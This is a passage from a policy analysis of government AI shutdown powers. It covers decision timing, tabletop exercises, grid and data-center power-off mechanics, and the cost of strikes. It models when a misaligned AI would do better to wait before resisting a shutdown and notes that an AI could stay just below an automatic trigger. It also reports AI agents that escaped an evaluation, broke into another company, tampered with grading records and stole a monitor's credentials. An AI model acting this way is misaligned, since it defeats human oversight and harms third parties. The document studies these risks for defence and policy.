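A simple model shows when waiting pays. Let *s* be the chance that a shutdown would work if the AI acted today, and *s*′ the chance that it would work later. Let *k* be the chance that developers replace, retrain or expose the AI in the meantime. The AI has a better chance of success if it waits when

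(1 − *k*) × (1 − *s*′) > 1 − *s*

Suppose a shutdown would work 90% of the time today but only 20% of the time in a few years, and developers have a 50% chance of removing the AI before then. The AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts now and a 40% chance if it waits, so it waits. If a shutdown today would work only half the time, the AI would have a 50% chance of success by acting now, so it should not wait.

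In this example, improving the switch from 50% to 90% reliable cuts the AI's chance of success only from 50% to 40%. The better switch also removes the early, clumsy attempt that would have warned everyone. Most triggers in the US and British schemes depend on something going visibly wrong, so they might catch careless systems and miss the most dangerous one. The US bill allows an order when a system conceals its intentions from a monitor, but only helps if someone notices the concealment.

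The same model supports a reply. If developers have a 90% chance of removing the AI before the switch stops working, an AI that waits has only an 8% chance of success. It would do slightly better to act now, even though a shutdown would probably succeed. Frequently testing and replacing AI systems therefore makes an off switch more useful, as does anything that keeps the switch effective as AI spreads.

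The argument also assumes that the AI has a lasting goal and can judge its odds well. The systems that have misbehaved so far have not waited. ITPro reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their agents escaped test environments and broke into other companies' systems. These incidents show that an off switch would be of some use. They are weaker evidence that every AI would reveal itself early, since an AI that was waiting would not appear in the reports. The argument, if convincing, is a reason to prefer the treaty's approach, which would stop training before a model became capable enough to wait.

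### Resilience as an alternative

Other critics think governments should put less effort into stopping AI and more into withstanding its effects. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They want governments to reform their institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

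In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands create single points of failure, because many people then depend on the same few models and companies. They preferred resilience because defenses spread across society still work when one of them fails. On this view, concentrating AI so that officials can switch it off more easily could make society more fragile.

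Brian Jackson of RAND reaches a similar conclusion by considering industrial accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents a normal part of life, costing from millions to billions of dollars. He compares them to fires, which can start small and spread, and concludes that countries should prepare for them as they did for wartime bombing and, after 2001, for terrorism.

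Jackson also thinks resilience could decide which country benefits most from AI. The first country to build advanced AI might lose much of the gain to accidents, and a slower country that handled accidents better might pull ahead. If governments believed this, they would have less reason to race, and MAIM's threats of sabotage would matter less.

Relying on resilience also has a weakness, since few countries have much of it. In November a House of Lords committee called Britain "underprepared" for potentially catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks by hostile states, and said the government's legislation was falling behind (Martin, 2026, in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Two government pilot programs found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, according to Narayan. That work is useful, but it also suggests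 that many flaws remain elsewhere. The latest Budget added £500 million for AI testing, cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

A more basic objection, from the people most worried about AI, is that Jackson's examples fall well short of national catastrophe, and no amount of preparation helps a society recover from extinction. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would reply that it isn't safe to base policy on the assumption of superintelligence, while Yudkowsky thinks any other assumption would be fatal.

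For less extreme emergencies, resilience and a shutdown power support each other. If a hospital can manage without a model for a day, officials can switch it off for that long and find out what went wrong.

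## Could a shutdown be decided in time?

A government with the power to switch off a dangerous AI system still has to use it before the system spreads or does its harm. Someone must notice that something is wrong, work out the cause, authorize a shutdown and carry it out. The shutdown comes in time only if

noticing + working out the cause + authorizing + carrying out < time until the system spreads or does its harm

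The steps can overlap. For example, a company might pause a program first and investigate afterward, so the second step would not add to the total time.

The time available depends on the danger. If AI systems that do their own research took months to reach superintelligence, governments would have time for several rounds of talks. The complaint and inspection procedure in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty could take about a week, which may be quick enough for a data center suspected of illegal training. An AI agent that is already breaking into other computers might leave only hours.

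There is little evidence on how long the four steps would take. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing a loss of control but very little about how to respond to one. The best evidence so far comes from a few exercises and one real incident.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. In each, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

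In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

The second turn was set a week later. Intelligence agencies had now confirmed that AI agents were acting on their own. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what their goals were.

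In every run, players wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected and to disconnect critical infrastructure, but doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or what to unplug first. They would also have needed help from the many companies that make and operate the equipment, some of them foreign. Some players wanted physical off switches in the machines, since remote commands might not work on an infected machine.

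The larger decisions depended on who the players thought was attacking. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilize before China could move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a runaway AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could have been disastrous.

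But some measures, which the players called "no-regret" options, made sense whoever was responsible. They included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. Officials can isolate a data center once they know the attack may be coming from it, and find out later whether the attacker is a foreign government, a criminal or the AI itself. A strike on a data center in another country would be much harder to justify before they know who the attacker is.

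The players also said that if they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they would favor preventive action even if it was disruptive. By the second turn, many thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and they said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

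RAND's designers chose the one-week gap between turns, so it is not an estimate of how long attribution would take. They also wrote the loss of human control into the scenario. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would argue about than of how quickly they would decide.

### Other exercises

In table-top exercises, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France struggled to decide whether they were in a crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the three exercises in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had not agreed in advance on what would count as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

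They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on its developer's account. In the story, the state had publicly backed and funded that developer, so acting against it would have meant admitting a failure of oversight. A government facing a runaway AI from a favored national company would have the same reasons to hesitate, although FlowGPT was misused rather than out of control.

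A frightened government might also move faster than its written procedures suggest. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another exercise in RAND's series, in which the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual process.

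An attacker could also exploit slow decisions. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two House committees played the US government during a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine played the Chinese government. The agent's attacks disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, and its strategy was to gain time more than to cause permanent damage. A country planning such an attack would benefit if American officials spent those days wondering whether they were dealing with a runaway AI.

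### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills, and they went looking for the answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Some of the dates for Hugging Face's side come from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

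| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training runs start leaving one another messages on a shared internal server, then use the server to reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation doesn't need to stop. |
| July 4–5 | The server fails under heavy use by the agents. Responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it and take it offline. |
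| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations on a rebuilt server. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face cuts off their access on July 13. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI was responsible. |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives a new alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the evaluation at 17:37. |
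| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident. |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved, including one last version that it finds on July 29. |

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part, with reduced safeguards for the test.

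The longest delay was in noticing the agents, since the alert on July 19 came about eleven and a half days after they returned to the internet. OpenAI then took only about five and a half hours to start stopping the evaluation. The same response might have limited the damage considerably if the alert had come sooner. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on July 11. If an alert had sounded at that moment, OpenAI could have begun stopping them at about 21:40. According to noze's timeline, the agents used a stolen credential to gain control of several of Hugging Face's internal computer clusters about an hour after that, at 22:43.

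OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the test. On June 27 its responders knew roughly what the agents were doing, and the company needed nobody's permission to stop its own test, but on-call staff decided that stopping was unnecessary. They lacked a rule telling them to stop when in doubt. A better alarm or a new law would not have helped that day. The delay also made the later agents more capable, because the research model trained while agents could use the server to exchange messages and reach the internet.

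Hugging Face acted before it knew the cause. It cut off the attackers on July 13, a week before anyone connected them to OpenAI, and reported the intrusion to the police without knowing whom to blame. That was possible because it only had to protect its own systems. It couldn't stop the agents at their source, and nobody else knew where the source was. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to July 16.)

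AI companies' safety rules hindered the investigation. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but leading commercial models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Government investigators could run into the same refusals, and a shutdown they ordered could also take away their best tool for understanding the emergency.

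The first response was fast, but the last step was slower. Although OpenAI owned the models and controlled the test environment, it did not find the last version of the research model until ten days after the July 19 alert. Earlier agents had also stored keys on the internal server, which a different unreleased model found on July 19 and used to regain administrator access.

These agents were trying to get test answers and weren't trying to avoid being shut down. Some did try to tamper with their records to fool the grading software, but OpenAI found that this did not affect the logs its graders and monitors used. They also obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. An AI trying to stay hidden could use such credentials to make the first step take much longer.

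### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have applied

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session. Even if the act had been law in July, it might not have allowed a shutdown order.

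The first difficulty is the exemption for testing. OpenAI was running a structured test when the agents escaped, and they were still working on their assigned tasks when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. The text before the US House of Representatives defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were clearly not part of one. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that the exemption applied.

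A second problem is that, as Broadband Breakfast points out, OpenAI had not released the main model, so it may fall into the bill's gap for internal systems. The bill would cover GPT-5.6 Sol more easily because OpenAI sells it. However, an order to shut down GPT-5.6 everywhere would be hard to call proportionate, because it would have cut off paying customers, whose version had safeguards that the test version lacked, while the research model kept running. OpenAI might also argue that GPT-5.6 does not meet the test based on the previous year's revenue, unless officials count the whole family of models as one technology.

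Officials would then have to decide which kind of covered incident had happened. The agents killed nobody, and no published estimate puts the damage near $100 million. Loss of control is the best fit, because the agents got around restrictions without permission. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were pursuing their assigned goal of solving the test, by means nobody intended. The bill's example of a system that alters its own safety restrictions supports the government's case.

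Even if the government had won all of these arguments, its order would have come late. The Secretary of Homeland Security has to address an order to a company, and until July 20 nobody knew the company was OpenAI. By then OpenAI had begun stopping the evaluation. An order might still have hurried the shutdown of the research models, which took until July 29.

The bill's reporting deadline would not have helped much either. It gives a company 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If the 15 days began on July 20, OpenAI could have waited until August 4, and by then it had shut down every version it knew about. If they began with the alert on June 27, the report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the break-in. But staff who thought the test could safely continue would probably not have reported it as a loss of control. For officials to act during an incident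 like this one, Congress would have to cover internal models and require companies to report suspicious behavior within a day or so, even during tests. Many of those reports would turn out to be about harmless behavior.

It is also unclear how officials would use their existing powers. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, five Democratic senators asked the administration on August 3 what standards it uses to decide that a model threatens national security and which legal authorities it intends to use. If officials have to settle those questions during an emergency, they will take longer to authorize a shutdown.

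### Automatic triggers

Stock exchanges avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance when to halt trading. American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. No official has to approve the halt, and traders know the rule beforehand. The exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic, and reopened each time.

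An automatic AI shutdown would remove the authorization step and most of the time spent working out the cause, but its trigger would be hard to choose. Automatic trading halts can use a share index, which is a single, widely trusted public number, but there is no equivalent for loss of control. Possible triggers include an AI agent crossing an important security boundary or using credentials that nobody gave it, but skilled hackers and misconfigured ordinary programs do these things too. An AI that knew the trigger could stay just short of it, and a rival company or hostile state could try to cause a shutdown.

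Trading halts can also make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Investors seem to have sold faster as the index neared the limit because they feared they would be unable to sell after it. An AI that expected a shutdown might likewise hurry to copy itself before triggering one.

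OpenAI has adopted something close to an automatic rule for its own research. Its most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. Under the new rule, the kind of doubt that let the June 27 evaluation continue should be enough to stop an evaluation.

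OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the company designed the monitoring after studying the incident. But OpenAI needed less than six hours to respond in July, so even a few hours' warning would have been useful.

This approach works well for research because a needless pause in testing only delays some engineers. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depend on could harm people who have nothing to do with the emergency. For those models, software could still take the mildest measures automatically, such as slowing a model down or suspending one suspicious account, and leave a full shutdown to a person.

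### How sure officials need to be

Some arithmetic shows how much evidence an official should want before ordering a full shutdown. All the figures that follow are illustrative. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *C* the cost of a shutdown, *L* the loss that the emergency threatens, and *e* the share of that loss that a shutdown would avert. The expected benefit of a shutdown is *p* × *e* × *L*. It exceeds the cost when

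*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

Suppose a shutdown would cost $5 billion and would avert half of the $1 trillion in losses threatened by an emergency. The shutdown is then worth ordering if the probability of a real emergency is above $5 billion divided by $500 billion, or 1%. The official should therefore order it even if there is a 98% chance that nothing is wrong.

Delay raises the threshold because a late shutdown averts less of the loss, so an official who waits will need stronger evidence to justify acting. If the AI has spread so far that a shutdown would avert only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 5%.

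The cost also depends on how long the shutdown lasts. When the US government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the model was offline for 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic then restored it with one added filter. If officials expect a shutdown to last a day and it lasts two and a half weeks, *C* might be many times larger than they assumed.

The calculation can't settle a disagreement about the danger. Yudkowsky would put the possible loss at everyone's life, which brings the threshold close to zero and makes almost any alarm a reason to act. The officials in the European exercises had no reliable way to estimate the risk, so a 1% threshold would have been of little use to them. They would have needed to agree, before the crisis, on a list of observable events that would count as enough evidence.

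### False alarms

With a threshold of 1%, most shutdowns will be mistakes. Suppose one real emergency happens every ten years, the alarm always detects it, and there is also one false alarm a year. Over ten years, officials would receive eleven alarms, ten of them false.

Each alarm would still have about a 9% chance of being real, well above the threshold. Ten out of eleven shutdowns would be responses to false alarms, but shutting down every time would cost $55 billion over the decade and avert $500 billion in losses, so on these figures the policy is clearly worthwhile.

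Officials might prefer to investigate each alarm before ordering a shutdown. If an investigation always found the truth, it would prevent ten needless shutdowns and save $50 billion, but it would also delay the response to the one real emergency. The saving equals 5% of the $1 trillion at stake, so investigating first is worthwhile only if a delayed shutdown would still avert more than 45% of the loss, compared with 50% for an immediate one. That might be true of a suspicious training run, but it is unlikely to be true of agents that can go from one server to control of several clusters in less than 13 hours, as OpenAI's did.

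Officials could pause a model briefly on weak evidence and use the time to decide whether to go further. Suppose that stopping a model for an hour costs $50 million and averts only 5% of the loss, because staff may not find the problem before they switch the model back on. The threshold for a pause is then 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold for a full shutdown.

This depends on false alarms being reasonably rare. If real emergencies came once a decade, the full shutdowns would stop being worthwhile at about ten false alarms a year. If they came only once a century, even one false alarm a year would be slightly too many.

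The public would probably lose patience much sooner. After three or four needless shutdowns, companies would lobby to weaken the government's power to order them, and a minister who had apologized for the last one would want to be nearly certain of the danger, rather than 1% sure, before ordering another. That would delay the shutdown if the next alarm were real.

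## What would cutting power or destroying a site stop, and at what cost?

The harm from a needless shutdown depends largely on how officials carry it out. Stopping one program for an hour may do very little harm, while a missile can leave a building unusable for most of a year. Either measure may also fail to stop the AI, because the machines may have another source of power or the model may be able to run elsewhere.

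### What each form of power-off does

The operator can end the program and leave the machines on. This takes effect quickly and is easy to undo, since the weights stay in storage and staff can reload them. But it fails if the software that carries out the order is not working.

In October 2025 that kind of software failed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that physical servers in Northern Virginia gradually lost contact with the system that manages them. Until they regained contact, the system could not change the state of their virtual machines, which presumably means it could not stop them. Virtual machines that were already running continued to run normally. A runaway AI that gained control of the management software could cause the same problem deliberately.

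Many data centers have an emergency power-off switch that disconnects a room's computers from both the grid and the batteries without going through the software. It is there mainly to protect firefighters from electrocution. Using it stops everything in the room at once, so other customers lose any unsaved work, and some of the equipment may not restart properly.

In March 2026, authorities cut power to an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates because of a fire after a drone strike, and Amazon needed permission to restore power, according to Tom's Hardware.

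Disconnecting a site from the grid may not stop its computers. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the usual backup in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Batteries take over instantly and last long enough for generators to start. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts. The generators can run as long as they have fuel, and a site with its own power plant may hardly need the grid.

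Some AI sites have much less backup power, because an interrupted training run can resume where it left off. Microsoft said in 2025 that one of its new sites had no backup generators or batteries for its AI chips because the grid there was reliable enough. Officials who planned to shut down a site by cutting its grid connection would need to know in advance how much backup power it had.

| Measure | What stops | What may keep running | What it takes to undo |
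|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the program | One model | Everything else in the building | Loading the weights again |
| Emergency power-off | All computers in the room | Other rooms and other sites | Checking the equipment, then restarting in stages |
| Disconnection from the grid | The outside electricity supply | Computers on batteries, generators or an on-site power plant | Reconnecting gradually |
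| Destruction | Machines in the damaged halls | Undamaged halls and other sites | Rebuilding and buying new chips |

### When Virginia's data centers left the grid

On July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six voltage drops within 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. Data centers together drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to their backup systems. Data Center Dynamics put their number at 60.

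NERC found that the utility had not disconnected any of the data centers. Many data centers have controls that count voltage disturbances and typically disconnect the site from the grid after three within a minute. Someone must then reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours. The controls were meant to keep the computers running, so anyone looking only at grid demand could have mistaken working data centers for ones that had shut down.

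A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took out a power line in Northern Virginia. According to PJM, which runs the grid there and in a dozen other states, 2,970 megawatts of data centers transferred to backup power first. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell almost 4%, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation to PJM's operating committee, Wharton (2026) called it the largest load transfer PJM had experienced.

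A government that ordered many data centers to shut down at once could cause the same surge, because the grid loses the demand whether the computers stop or switch to generators. High voltage and frequency can damage grid equipment or cause further disconnections. In July 2026, PJM's operators quickly reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

These events suggest that the grid could withstand the loss of any one AI site operating today. Even Colossus 2's computing hardware would draw less power than the demand the grid lost in 2024, though cooling would add to the site's draw and a local network might be weaker than Virginia's. Shutting down several of the largest sites in one region would be riskier. Officials could stagger the shutdowns by a few minutes to give grid operators time to adjust, but the last sites would then run longer. They would also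 need to stagger the sites' return, because NERC warns that large users could cause problems if they reconnect in an uncontrolled way.

Regulators want data centers to stay connected during minor faults. Six days before the 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable reliability standards for data centers and similar users. The first phase is due by December 31, 2026, but PJM doesn't expect the requirements for staying connected during voltage disturbances until 2027.

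### Texas's power to disconnect large users

In June 2025 Texas adopted a law that lets its grid operator, ERCOT, disconnect data centers remotely when the grid is under extreme stress. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* notes that people have also called this a "kill switch." It differs a good deal from the kind that Lieu or Sobel proposed.

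The compulsory part concerns "firm load shed", when utilities black out customers because there isn't enough electricity for everyone. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires utilities to have a way to cut off customers connected at transmission voltage, the high voltage used to carry power over long distances, and any necessary equipment must be in place before the customer is connected. The rule covers only customers connected after December 31, 2025, and exempts critical industrial users and critical natural gas facilities.

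That power has no minimum size. The law's 75-megawatt threshold applies to the standards for connecting new or expanded sites, and the state's utility commission can lower the threshold for those standards. It also applies to a voluntary program in which large users offer to reduce their demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* (Moore, 2025) summarizes the whole law as covering projects over 75 megawatts, which is slightly misleading.

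The connection standards also let ERCOT, when it has used nearly all its other reserves, have a utility tell a large site to either start its backup generators or reduce its demand. This applies only to sites whose generators can supply at least half their needs.

Both choices relieve the grid equally, but in an AI emergency, a site that switched to its own generators would be obeying the order while keeping the model running. ERCOT probably couldn't use these powers against a runaway AI unless there was also an electricity shortage. A law written for AI would have to cover the site's own generators and batteries, but it could still follow the Texas practice of installing the equipment and agreeing on a procedure before the site opens.

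### What the October 2025 outage disrupted

The AWS outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 to 2:20 p.m. the next day. Two automated programs had interfered with each other while updating the same address record and left it blank, so other software could no longer find a widely used database.

The effects spread far beyond Virginia. TechSpot reports that Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received more than 17 million reports from users in 60 countries, including over six million from the United States. *Banks among companies hit by AWS internet outage* (Claridge, 2025) reports that people in Britain lost access to banking apps and the tax authority's services.

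Hospitals also had trouble. Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (2025) cites a hospital technology chief who said at least ten National Health Service sites had lost systems, and some hospital trusts went back to paper records. MedCity News (2026) reports that Tufts Medicine in Boston had delays processing lab results. But Tufts said the outage never compromised clinical care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AWS outage disrupts Tufts Medicine; other health systems unaffected*. The hospitals could use slower methods for a day, but a longer outage would have been harder to manage.

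Companies can run their services in several regions so that one failure doesn't stop everything, but many don't. Doug Madory of the network analysis firm Kentik told Fortune (2025) that Amazon's Virginia region handles "orders of magnitude" more data than its next nearest, in Ohio. Even applications that run worldwide often keep essential functions in Virginia, such as checking users' identities. Switching off one American data center might therefore interrupt services in countries whose governments had no say in the decision.

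Recovery took much longer than the repair. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the missing records by 2:25 a.m., but the outage continued for almost twelve more hours. So many servers tried to reconnect that the management system could not keep up, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Some customers' data warehouses were unavailable until 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than 28 hours after the trouble began. If a government ordered a one-hour shutdown of a cloud region, its customers might well lose service for a day.

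Cutting power to the whole Virginia region for as long as the 2025 outage lasted would have done more harm, because it would also have stopped the virtual machines that kept running. But an AI emergency would rarely require switching off a whole cloud region. The largest AI sites contain mostly AI chips, so shutting one down would mainly affect people who rely on its models. The 2025 outage interrupted ordinary cloud services, so it is poor evidence of how much harm shutting down an AI site would do.

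### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iran attacked Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in early March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with it. Drones "directly struck" two data centers in the UAE, and another drone caused damage by landing near a third site in Bahrain, according to AWS's statement in Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water used to put out fires did more damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

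Kahn (2026) reported that banking and payment services were among those that failed. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centers that can take over from one another in a fire or power cut. The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones together, so the usual backup plans within the region failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Later in March, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again. The UAE strike was the first known military disruption of a data center run by a major American technology company, according to Reuters, as cited in The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

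At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, and its status page listed 37 services there as disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). By mid-September, AWS had announced that it could not recover resources and data held only in one of its UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers in both countries had permanently lost data (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). AWS was replacing equipment but gave no date for restoring service.

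The strikes therefore disabled computing hardware for more than six months, far longer than any power cut in this section, but they were much less effective at stopping customers' work. Haranas quotes AWS as saying that most customers had resumed work in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. An AI developer with its model weights stored elsewhere could do the same.

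Even in the damaged UAE region, some customers' software was still running normally at the end of April, according to the AWS update quoted by Tom's Hardware. An attacker who needed to stop one particular model would have to check afterward whether it had been running in the part that failed.

An attack on an AI site might have different effects. The sites hit here were general cloud data centers, and Amazon has not said how many AI chips it lost. A company whose model needed tens of thousands of the newest chips would have more trouble finding replacement capacity than a bank that needed a few servers. The attacks also took place during a war, so we can learn little from them about how a country at peace would respond to an attack.

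Strikes may change how companies build data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues expected most to stay above ground because burying them is expensive, but *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the UAE is considering underground sites. If other countries followed, strikes would become less useful as a last resort.

### How much time destruction buys

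A power-off lasts as long as whoever controls the building wants it to. Destruction removes that choice, at least for the machines inside. But the owner doesn't necessarily have to wait for new ones, so the delay to an AI project is roughly

the time to replace the site or the time to move the work elsewhere, whichever is shorter

If rebuilding a cluster would take nine months but the owner could rent another of the same size after six weeks, destroying the first would delay the project by six weeks. If the only cluster available were a third as powerful, the remaining training would also take about three times as long. Destruction delays a project most when it already uses the largest cluster it can get, and least when the model is finished and needs only a few dozen chips to run.

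If Colossus 2 were destroyed, replacing its 1,475,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $46 billion, not counting the building. This assumes a price of about $31,000 per H100, based on Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for sixteen. The real cost is probably lower because newer chips provide more computing power for the money. A large company might be able to afford it, though getting enough chips might be harder than paying for them. Haranas reports that Amazon alone planned to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly infrastructure.

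A government that controls the building can get most of the benefit of destroying it by turning off the power and posting guards. The owner keeps its property, and officials can restore power if they made a mistake. Investigators also keep records that a fire could destroy, showing what the model did and where it might have copied itself.

Destroying a data center is therefore hard to justify at home, where the authorities could enter the building instead. The case for it is stronger when the data center is in another country whose government refuses to act. Even then, officials should be much surer of the danger before ordering a strike than before ordering a pause, because a strike does far more harm.

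### Keeping AI apart from essential services

A shutdown would do less harm if hospitals and banks did not share machines with the AI that officials wanted to stop. The simplest way to separate them is to keep the most capable models in their own buildings, and the largest AI sites already come close to this. Hendrycks and colleagues want remote sites with their own electricity, which would separate them further.

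Separate buildings would be harder to arrange for models that businesses use every day. A bank may want a model close to its own data, and a cloud company can use its chips more efficiently when many customers share them. A-Team Insight points out that trading, settlement and compliance systems may depend on the same infrastructure as the AI. It proposes dividing the software instead, so that an operator can isolate a high-risk system without disabling unrelated services.

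The operator would withdraw the system's credentials, block its access to tools and sensitive data, and freeze tasks waiting to run, because jobs started by an AI agent can keep running after the agent stops. A-Team Insight considers this more proportionate than a power cut but harder to do, because the operator must already know what the AI is connected to. Without that knowledge, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and switching off services that many people need.

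Dividing the software also works only if the AI can't get past the divisions. OpenAI's escaped agents used stolen credentials to move between systems, and a more capable AI might similarly get into a hospital's systems in the same data center. Officials would then still need the emergency power-off, so it would be safer to house the models that worry them most in separate rooms or buildings.

Britain's cybersecurity bill could make a last-resort shutdown harder or easier, depending on how regulators apply it. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan told MPs that disruption at a data center can "cascade through essential services" (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*). The bill would make operators plan for redundancy and recovery, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. It would cover shared data centers above one megawatt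 and single-company ones of ten megawatts or more. Redundancy keeps a hospital's records available when officials turn off a building, but it can also restart a rogue model in another building. Regulators could ask operators to record which systems should move automatically in an emergency and which should stay off until a person approves the restart.

None of these measures helps a hospital that depends on the AI model itself. If doctors use a model to read scans, they lose it when officials shut it down, wherever the hospital keeps its records. The hospital would need a second model without the first one's faults, or enough staff who could still read scans themselves.

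## Would a threat to strike another country's data center be believed?

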